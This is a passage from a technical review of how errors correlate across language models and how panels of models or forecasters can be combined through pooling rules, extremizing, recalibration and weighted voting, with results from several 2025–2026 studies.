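Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but amounted to only about 2.2 effective votes. The count was also low on two other sets of language-inference questions (2.35 and 2.48) and on a test of which of two chatbot replies is better (1.99).

Pairs of models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than pairs from different developers, with averages of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three pairs with the highest correlations all combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 0.60. Kohli also tried a panel with only the best judge from each model family. That panel of seven was worth 1.93 votes, less than the original panel of nine, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

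Chen measured similarly small gaps among fifteen models. On a hard benchmark, the figures were 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them, and on an easier mixture they were 0.53 and 0.46. The language-model judges in *SynthAVE* had a much wider gap, so family matters more on some tasks than on others. In the Colombian data, models grouped by ability rather than by maker; for example, Claude Opus answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet.

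People may share fewer mistakes than models do. Kohli simulated panels of ten annotators by drawing labels from the 100 that people had given each item, and these panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The comparison favours the humans, however, because the label counted as correct was the one most of those same annotators chose.

### Questions that defeat every model

You can't calculate how often a whole panel is wrong from pairwise figures, so Chen counted those cases directly. The pool included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many smaller models. The mathematics rows below cover 67 models, the programming row covers 18, and the multiple-choice science row covers 52.

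| Task | Questions | Every model wrong | All-wrong rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to about 3%) |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

Adding a model to a panel cannot raise its all-wrong rate, so any smaller panel from the same pool would have a rate at least as high on these mathematics questions. The shortcut based on average correlation predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.1% for the first row, less than half the true rate. The intervals are wide because there are few cases.

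The two science rows cover the same kind of question in different formats. Chen took 79 multiple-choice questions on which at least one model had always been right, removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and on ten questions no model was right. Another panel of five language models graded these answers, so some of the grades may also contain shared errors.

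Guessing explains much of the contrast. If 52 models each picked one of four options blindly, the chance that all of them would miss is about one in three million. On a multiple-choice test, at least one model will therefore almost always answer correctly, even if only by a lucky guess that nobody could have identified in advance. An engineer who asks for a bracket's maximum load in newtons is asking a free-response question, so they should not rely on an all-wrong rate from a multiple-choice test. Chen counted a question as all-wrong whether or not the wrong answers matched. When models give different loads, the engineer can at least take the disagreement as a warning.

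Separately trained models sometimes miss the same question because of the question itself. Manrique and colleagues examined the five legal questions that all fifteen models missed. In two, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. Another asked about a specific resolution whose text the models had not received, so adding more models would not have helped. Of the other two, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine.

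### What causes the overlap

Most explanations for shared errors start with how developers build models. Researchers have tested only some of these explanations, and the best evidence concerns wrong answers that many models tend to give.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) isolates this effect by keeping each question and its correct answer fixed and changing only how well known the wrong options are. Accuracy dropped sharply when the wrong options were popular. Across 22 models, about 29% of the errors were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the wrong options were less popular, so the models plainly had the knowledge in those cases. In a further test, five models first answered without seeing any options. When popular wrong options were then added to the questions they had answered correctly, 99.8% of their errors were choices better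 known than the correct answer.

Fame is much the same in every large collection of text, so it could pull different models toward the same wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) looked for such cases among 2,925 questions designed to set a strong association against a deciding detail. All eight model settings missed the same ten questions. In each, the wrong candidate fitted the obvious association, but a condition in the question ruled it out. Ten is a small number compared with the 1,489 questions that at least one setting missed.

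Wrong options written by a model may be especially tempting to models. In a test of social reasoning, *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) gave each question one wrong option written by an expert and two written by a Qwen model. The expert's option attracted 22% of errors, compared with the 33% expected if all three were equally tempting. The figure was nearly the same for Qwen models (21.0%) and for all others (22.9%), so the preference for model-written options was not specific to Qwen models. Benchmarks with machine-written options may therefore show more matching errors than a panel of models would make on real questions.

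Wrong options designed to resemble the right one do not always attract more errors. *Mind's Eye* (2026) gave models puzzles about visual patterns that included some of these options, but the models' errors were spread roughly evenly over all the wrong options.

Researchers most often attribute shared mistakes to shared training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that models reproduce factual errors from their training data, although later training removes some common misconceptions. Two models that learned from the same mistaken page could therefore make the same mistake. An obvious test would be to train similar language models on separate collections of text and measure how much of the overlap in errors disappears. None of the large studies that counted shared errors did this. The closest evidence is from image classifiers, where *No One Representation to Rule Them All*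 found that models differed more in their errors when they had learned from different datasets.

Models may also share a misunderstanding broader than a single false fact. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked Claude and Gemini models to guess the coefficients in statistical regressions. A coefficient gives the effect of one variable with the others held fixed, which can differ greatly from that variable's overall association with the outcome. The models' errors had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, partly because the models confused these effects with overall associations. When the researchers removed the part of the errors due to this confusion, the correlations fell on real datasets with closely related variables. They persisted on artificial, randomised data, so the confusion cannot be the only cause.

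Training on other models' outputs is a plausible cause of shared mistakes, but nobody has tested this properly. Kim and colleagues found that Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two are related. Copying, a common ancestor or a licensing arrangement could each explain this agreement, and outsiders cannot tell which. If the developers released the models' weights, the tests by Zhu and colleagues would detect reworked weights, but not a model that had only been trained on another's answers.

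Evidence is mostly indirect on how shared mistakes are affected by post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. They also found that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse, and that harder questions raised similarity only slightly. These were preliminary comparisons of existing models, which differ in many ways at once.

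Kohli ran a controlled comparison to test the effect of step-by-step reasoning, which post-training encourages. Asking the nine judges to reason this way before answering raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels had almost no effect.

Some of the overlap in published data comes from the test itself. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might indicate missing knowledge. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. The pattern depended mainly on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it cannot account for the overlap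 among strong models, but it is a good reason to shuffle the options before measuring a panel's errors.

### Similar wording is a poor guide

A buyer who cannot remove the causes of shared mistakes can still try to choose models that fail on different cases. The simplest approach would be to choose models whose answers look different.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared the meaning of 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues say the causes remain unclear but may include shared data or synthetic text.

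Two answers can score as highly similar even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Some convergence remains, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Convergence also appears in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, where fifteen models from three developers wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river.

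A panel needs models that make different errors. Comparing the models' metaphors does not test for this, because a metaphor cannot be wrong. Two models can word their answers differently and still share a misconception, for example about aluminium.

### Measuring diversity with a compression program

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether the structure of models' answers predicts shared mistakes better than their meaning does. Its measure uses a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If two answers share many patterns, compressing them together saves space.

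They began with up to 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. For two answers *x* and *y*, let *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*) be their compressed lengths and *C*(*xy*) the compressed length of both joined together. The distance between the answers is

distance = (*C*(*xy*) − smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*).

Suppose one answer compresses to 400 bytes and the other to 500. If the joined text compresses to 700 bytes, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If the second answer largely repeats the first and the joined text compresses to 520 bytes, the distance falls to 0.24.

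This raw distance also depends on how long the answers are and which characters they contain. To correct for that, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters of every answer twenty times, which changed their order but kept the length and mix of characters the same, and measured the distances between the scrambled versions. For each request, they used a regression across all 703 pairs of models to predict the real distances from the scrambled ones. A pair's diversity score is the part of the real distance that the regression did not predict, averaged over the 100 requests. A positive score means that the two models arrange their text more differently than expected from length and characters alone.

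The correction is essential. Without it, pairs with a larger raw distance actually shared slightly more mistakes.

The researchers then gave the models ten benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and common misconceptions, and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair of models, they took the comparisons in which at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated the chance level from the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same question. This accounts for attractive wrong options better than assuming that all wrong options are equally likely.

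Pairs of models with higher diversity scores shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the pairs' ranking. The correlation weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the diversity score was held fixed.

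Even a weak relationship can be useful if it is easy to exploit. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible panels of five models and took the 200 most diverse. They compared these with other panels of equally accurate models by majority vote, which required at least three members to give the same answer.

| Per 100 questions | Most diverse panels | Panels of equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
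| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse panels gave about 10% fewer wrong answers. All five members were wrong on only 0.39 fewer questions per hundred, so most of the gain came from avoiding wrong majorities on questions that at least one member answered correctly. When the rule required four matching votes out of five, the diverse panels abstained more often and were no more accurate on the questions they answered.

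The comparison is between diverse panels and panels of similar models, so it does not show that a diverse panel beats its best member. It also covers only questions with fixed answers, not engineering designs or medical images. The method's main advantage is that the diversity score can be calculated without an answer key. That makes it a reasonable first filter for an engineer who has tested only a few brackets, though measuring shared errors directly is better once several hundred have been tested.

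### Different models or more samples from one

Asking one good model several times is simpler than buying access to several models. Chen compared the two approaches using six models of similar quality, which scored between 74% and 86.5%. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for two samples from the best model. By the formula for effective votes, three different models count as 1.6 independent votes, while three samples from the best model count as 1.2.

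With three answers on each side, the mixed panel was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points, with a range of 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of splitting the data. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. These gains are modest and depend on finding several models of nearly equal quality.

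Combining numerical estimates can also help because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the weights of people and small objects and the prices of products from photographs, using 100 items of each kind. In one example, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL guessed a person's weight too low and Llama 3.2 guessed too high, so the median came closer to the truth than any of the three.

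For the two weight tasks, the study also varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and asked each model 75 times per image. The extra randomness had no significant benefit. One answer from each of three models, with the randomness turned off, generally did as well or better at a fraction of the cost. The models were small and from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. But the reason for the result should still apply, because resampling doesn't remove a model's own bias.

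### Weaker but more varied members

Adding poor models makes a group's errors more diverse, because they fail in many different ways, but it rarely helps. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the fifteen models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points worse on the hard benchmark and 2 points worse on the easier one. Groups with less similar errors did slightly better, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

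The majority vote of Kohli's panel was also less accurate than its best judge on three of four tests, by 6.5, 2.5 and 2.8 points, and matched it on the fourth. Dropping a good model can also help if it mostly repeats the others. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, even though Gemini was more accurate than four of the other eight judges.

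Kim and colleagues compared strong, similar models with a more varied set in a simulated job market, where each firm used a language model to rank applicants. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each of five developers. Those models were more accurate but also more alike than models picked at random, and their accuracy mattered more than their similarity. When twenty firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt poor fits, but a good applicant whom one model had misjudged could not count on another firm's model to rank them correctly.

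Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time, all fail together on 5% of cases, and otherwise err independently. Their errors have a correlation of 0.47, and their majority is right 94.2% of the time. Three models with completely independent errors would match that if each were right about 85.4% of the time. In this example, complete independence is worth between four and five percentage points of individual accuracy. No panel in these studies came close to complete independence. An engineer should first discard models that are clearly less accurate on brackets, then look for differences among the rest.

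## Combining probabilities: when the average is too cautious

Suppose the engineer keeps three good models and asks each for the probability that a new bracket will hold. All three are calibrated, half of all brackets hold, and each model gives 70%. The average is also 70%, but the right pooled probability depends on how much the models' evidence overlaps.

If all three models worked from the same evidence, the second and third forecasts add nothing to the first, and the combined probability is still 70%. If each model had independent evidence, the combined probability is 92.7%. A forecast of 70% means odds of 7:3, and the odds multiply as they did for the five yeses, so three forecasts bring them from 1:1 to (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1.

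The starting probability matters too. For independent evidence, the general rule is

pooled odds = *o* × (*o*₁/*o*) × (*o*₂/*o*) × (*o*₃/*o*),

where *o* stands for the starting odds and *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ for the odds from the three models. If 90% of brackets normally hold, a forecast of 70% is bad news about this one. Three independent pieces of bad news bring the pooled probability down to 13.6%, far below any of the forecasts.

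*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) says the best strategy in theory is to pool the evidence itself. But it quotes an older warning that this is nearly always impossible, because there is too much data, companies keep information confidential, and experts cannot explain their own intuitions. All three obstacles apply to commercial AI models.

Even a long record of good calibration does not reveal the overlap. Guo, Li and Mu (2026) give an example in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* with two weather forecasters and a period divided into thirds. The first forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain on every day of the first two thirds and a 2/3 chance on every day of the last. The second gives 2/3 in the first third and 1/3 after that. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet it never rains in the middle third, when both give 1/3.

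Because the second forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 2/3 of days in the first third. The first forecaster is calibrated too, so it must rain on 1/3 of days in the first two thirds combined, which means the middle third has to be dry. Averaging the forecasts gives a 33% chance of rain on those dry days, and the rule for independent evidence gives 24%. Someone who compared the pairs of forecasts with the weather would soon notice the pattern, but no formula could derive it from the two numbers alone.

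### Formulas for a pooled probability

The most common rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of the forecasts:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

The weights are not negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the ordinary average.

The log-odds pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead, then converts the result back to a probability:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *w*ₙ ln(*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)).

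Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%, because a small change in probability there changes the odds by a large factor. Moving from 50% to 51% raises the odds by only about 4%, whereas moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them.

Extremizing pushes a pooled probability further from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor *d* greater than 1:

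ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *d* × average of ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

For the engineer's three models and a starting probability of 50%, *d* = 1 is correct if the evidence is identical and *d* = 3 if it is independent. If the evidence partly overlaps, the best value is usually between 1 and 3. But the formula always pushes the pooled probability away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction. If 90% of brackets normally hold, three independent forecasts of 70% should combine to a probability below 70%, but extremizing raises it above 70%.

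The beta-transformed pool first takes the linear pool and then bends the result along an adjustable curve:

*P* = *B*(*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ).

*B* is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, *B* is a straight line and the probabilities don't change. If both are 2, *B*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, which pushes probabilities away from 50%. Equal values below 1 pull them towards 50%. Gneiting and Ranjan favour this flexibility because the linear pool can't correct in both directions.

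The rules can give very different answers to the same forecasts.

| Rule | Three forecasts of 70% | Forecasts of 50% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 70% | 74.5% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 70% | 90.9% |
| Beta-transformed pool, α = β = 2 | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| Log-odds pool, extremized with *d* = √3 | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Independent evidence, starting from 50% | 92.7% | 99% |

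The first two rules leave a unanimous forecast unchanged, which can be a mistake. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, describes an example. Two members of a central bank committee are judging whether a rise in interest rates will do only limited harm to both the labour market and the property market. Laura, a labour specialist, gives a 90% chance of limited harm to the labour market and a 10% chance for the property market. Ray, a property specialist, gives 10% for labour and 90% for property. Each therefore puts the chance of limited harm to both markets at 9%, and any linear pool of their answers is also 9%.

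The specialists agree on the 9% for opposite reasons. If the committee trusted each specialist on their own subject and treated the two effects as independent, it would get 81%. Extremizing the unanimous answer with *d* = √3 would instead lower it to 1.8%. An engineer whose bracket depends on both the alloy and the weld can avoid this mistake by asking the models about each separately.

### How averaging makes calibrated forecasts too cautious

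Suppose two calibrated models have independent evidence, half of all brackets hold, and each model always gives either 70% or 30%.

| Forecasts | Share of brackets | Average forecast | Brackets that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 29% | 70% | 84.5% |
| One 70%, one 30% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 30% | 29% | 30% | 15.5% |

The average is too cautious whenever the models agree. Its Brier score is still better than either model's, at 0.193 against 0.210. The correct pooled probabilities, in the last column, would score 0.181. Averaging therefore achieves a little more than half of the possible improvement, but it worsens calibration.

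Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that this is a general problem. If calibrated forecasts differ from one another, a linear pool that gives weight to each of them is not calibrated, and it is too cautious. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, have a short derivation. When a forecast of *p* is calibrated, its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of *p*(1 − *p*) from the actual Brier score therefore gives a number that is zero for calibrated forecasts, positive for over-confident ones and negative for over-cautious ones. They call it the deviation from calibration (DC), and show that

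DC of the average = average DC of the members − sum over all *i* and *j* of *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ × mean of (*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ)².

The last term can only lower the result, and it grows as the members' forecasts diverge. In the example, both models have a DC of zero. Their forecasts differ by 0.4 on 42% of brackets, so the mean squared difference is 0.067, and the average has a DC of −0.034.

This also explains why averaging so often seems to improve calibration. If the members are over-confident, their DC is positive, and averaging brings it closer to zero. Suppose each of the two models gave 90% where 70% would have been right, and 10% where 30% would have been right. Each model's 90% would then be 20 percentage points too high. But when both gave 90%, 84.5% of those brackets would hold, so the average would be only 5.5 points too high.

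The same is true of forecasts of a quantity. Suppose one model predicts that a bracket will break at 10 kilonewtons and another predicts 14, each with a standard deviation of 1. An equal mixture of the two forecasts has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2.2. Hora proved in 2004 that mixing two different calibrated forecasts of this kind always produces an uncalibrated one. But if the models were over-confident, the wider spread may be closer to the truth. Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains the linear pool's long success, since it tends to add spread and real forecasts often have too little.

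### Networks that differ only in their seed

Engineers usually average the probabilities from several copies of a neural network, and for years they reported that this improved calibration. Rahaman and Thiery trained thirty networks on each of several small sets of images. The average was always less confident than the individual networks, which improved calibration only when those networks were over-confident.

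Some modern training methods leave networks under-confident. One of them, mixup, trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Averaging the predictions of such networks makes their calibration worse. With MC-Dropout, a common way of producing varied predictions from a network, the expected calibration error on a set of images in 100 categories rose from 4.9% for single models to 9.1% for the combination.

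*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) explains why averaging the probabilities of perfectly calibrated models gives an under-confident result whenever the combination is more accurate than its members. Suppose each network is right on 80% of images and gives its chosen answer an average probability of 80%. If averaging the networks raises accuracy to 85%, the combined confidence should also be 85%, but it cannot exceed 80%. A network whose top answer differs from the group's gives the group's answer a lower probability than it gives its own, so the group's confidence is at most the average of the members' confidences.

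The remedy is to pool the probabilities first and recalibrate afterwards, because recalibrating each model before averaging would make the average too cautious again. Rahaman and Thiery average the networks' probabilities and then apply temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes/no question, this multiplies the log-odds by 1/*T*, so a temperature below 1 is a form of extremizing. They choose *T* on held-out cases. In their experiments with little training data, this could halve the calibration error of an ordinary average.

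It also needs few held-out cases, because it fits only one number. Rahaman and Thiery tried more flexible methods with many parameters, but these overfitted their very small held-out sets. For an engineer with a few dozen tested brackets, a single factor is likewise a better choice than an elaborate curve.

### El Niño: more accurate, less well calibrated

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, December 2025) shows the same effect in forecasts of the El Niño cycle. McAfee and Barnes trained networks to predict sea-surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific up to two years ahead. The networks took three months of simulated data on sea temperature, heat stored in the upper ocean and wind, and gave a probability for each of four phases, from La Niña to El Niño. The study used three ensembles built from different training periods, each with 100 networks that differed only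 in their random seed.

Averaged over all forecast ranges, every ensemble was more accurate than each of its 100 members but had a worse calibration error than almost all of them. The ensembles were still fairly well calibrated, and they erred by being too cautious, mainly in forecasts for the next few months. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, an ensemble could have a worse Brier score than its best member despite being more accurate.

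McAfee and Barnes point out that this contradicts the usual finding that ensembles improve calibration. Their individual networks were already well calibrated, so there was no over-confidence for averaging to cancel. They fixed the problem with temperature scaling, fitting a separate temperature for each forecast range. This brought the ensembles' calibration error back within the range of the individual networks' and removed the short-range disadvantage in the Brier score.

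Averaging is still useful. McAfee and Barnes show that an ensemble's Brier score is lower, and therefore better, than the average of its members' scores by exactly the variance of the members' probabilities. Averaging therefore helps most when members disagree. In simulations of a warmer future, the networks became less accurate and disagreed more, and the ensemble's advantage over a typical member grew. Most of the benefit of adding networks came from the first ten to twenty.

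### Ten runs of one forecaster

Language models can also forecast elections, product launches and economic data, and extremizing their combined forecasts has brought large gains. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs one forecasting agent ten times on each question. Each run searches the news independently and produces a probability. All ten runs use the same language model, so this is a panel of resampled answers rather than separately trained models, but the runs can find different evidence because they search separately.

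Alur and colleagues compared several ways of combining the ten probabilities on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.118–0.120 |
| A language model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A language model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Average of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that searches for more evidence | 0.1125 |
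| Average of the ten, extremized | 0.1076 |

A language model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than a simple average of them. Its reasoning showed that it overweighted outliers. The successful supervisor had a narrower task. It identified what the runs disagreed about, searched for facts that could settle the disagreement, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident in the change.

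Extremizing improved the score more than four times as much as the supervisor did. Alur and colleagues extremized with Platt scaling, which normally fits a curve to the log-odds of past forecasts, but they instead multiplied the log-odds by √3, a value recommended in an earlier theoretical paper. They report the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system with the supervisor as for extremizing without it, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds after extremizing.

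Extremizing can help because the forecasters hold partly different evidence, as in the example of the three models, or because each forecaster is too cautious. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to hedge towards 50%, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right, and they suspect that post-training with human feedback is responsible. The most effective factor for their system was 2.27, compared with 1.72 for a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Ten runs of one model probably share more evidence than a group of people does, so the higher factor more likely reflects hedging than separate evidence.

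The right factor therefore depends on the models and the questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted it on a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, better than no correction but worse than the fixed value of √3. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, did worse, scoring 0.1134 when fitted on the other set.

The wrong factor could lead the engineer to skip a test that was needed. The panel in the first example gave 97%, and skipping the rig test required 99%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 turns 97% into 99.8%, so the engineer would skip the test without learning anything new about the bracket. If the original 97% was already calibrated, 3% of such brackets would still break. Extremizing is safe only after a check on held-out brackets has shown that the pooled probabilities are too cautious.

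The system scored 0.1076 on these questions and the superforecasters scored 0.1110, which makes them statistically indistinguishable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* extends that conclusion to AI models more generally in 2026.

Adding a forecast can also help when it is less accurate than the one already available. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system 0.126. A blend that gave the market about two thirds of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. On 76 easier questions, the system scored much better than the market (0.075 against 0.097), and the blend was slightly worse than the system alone.

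### When learned weights beat equal ones

Giving better forecasters more weight is an obvious idea, and for forecasts of a quantity the best weights have a simple formula. Bates and Granger worked it out in 1969 for two unbiased forecasts. If their errors have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *r*, the first forecast should get the weight

*w*₁ = (*s*₂² − *r**s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r**s*₁*s*₂),

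and the second gets the rest. Suppose one model's estimates of breaking load are typically off by 1 kilonewton and another's by 2. If their errors are independent, the better model gets 80% of the weight, and the typical error falls to 0.89. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better model gets all of the weight, and the second model is useless. Above 0.5, its weight becomes negative.

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the error sizes and the correlation from limited data. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and found that simple averages are hard to beat, even with methods that should be better in theory. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. One explanation is that equal weights do not have to be estimated, so they add no estimation error.

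Learned weights did help in the ForecastBench study by Peng and colleagues, which tested whether two weaker language models could match a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. They fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. In each group, they compared pairs of weaker forecasters with the forecaster that had the best Brier score on the test half.

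| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did so | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The figure of 11 out of 16 is easy to overrate because Peng and colleagues picked the winning pair in each group, from about 70 on average, by its results on the test questions. Someone choosing a pair in advance would not have those results, and most pairs did worse than the best model. The last column is more useful to a buyer because it shows that, with learned weights, a pair almost always did at least as well as both of its members. Pooling is therefore attractive to anyone who cannot use the strongest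 model, for instance because of its price or because data must stay on site.

Unlike the weights in an ordinary average, those in the learned linear pool did not have to add up to 1. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4, for example, turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%. The pool could therefore correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low while combining them. Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating single models could not generally explain the gains. The pooled forecasts were also well calibrated, with a calibration error no worse than the best model's for 69% of the pairs.

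The results depended heavily on the kind of question. Pairs did particularly well on finance, where the best single models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247. Those models were not hard to beat, since answering 50% every time would score 0.25. On politics, the best single models scored between 0.075 and 0.111. Using more than two models added little. The number of groups with a successful combination rose from 11 to 12 with three models and returned to 11 with four or five.

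### The median of ten bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run the longest series of public contests between pooled AI forecasts and pooled human ones. Outside developers and Metaculus enter bots, which are programs that research a question and submit probabilities. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and ten professional forecasters into another. A team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities for yes/no questions and a linear pool of their distributions for numerical ones. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on separate questions that the professionals do not answer, which avoids the hindsight problem in the ForecastBench pairs.

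*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score in each contest. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
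| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. This does not prove they are equal, because there were few questions. In spring, with 99 questions, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

Pooling seems to have helped the bots get this close. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The differences between those team sizes were too small to identify the best one, but performance declined beyond ten members and levelled off at around fifty. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, as badly as the ten best bots had done two years earlier.

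## Aggregators that return one answer: votes, learned weights and discussion

Many answers are not numbers, so an aggregator can't take their average or median. If the engineer asks five models which alloy to use for the bracket, or why the last bracket cracked, the aggregator must still return a single answer. It can count votes, give some votes more weight, send each question to one chosen model, or give all the answers to another model that writes the final one. Some designs also let the models read each other's answers before giving their final answers.

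### Counting and weighting votes

Plurality voting returns the answer with the most votes. Majority voting, in the strict sense that Li and colleagues use, returns an answer only if more than half of the models gave it. The two rules give the same result on a yes/no question with an odd number of models, but they can differ on an open question. If two of five models name the same alloy and the other three each name a different one, plurality voting returns the alloy with two votes and majority voting returns nothing.

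Neither rule needs any cases with known answers, but both give the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. Weighted voting corrects this. If the question is yes/no and the errors are independent, the best weight for a model that is right with probability *p* is

weight = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The better model should therefore outvote two of the weaker ones (1.69) but not three (2.54). Using the accuracies themselves as weights would let the two weaker models win, by 1.4 to 0.9. A model at 50% gets no weight, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, because a yes from it is evidence that the answer is no.

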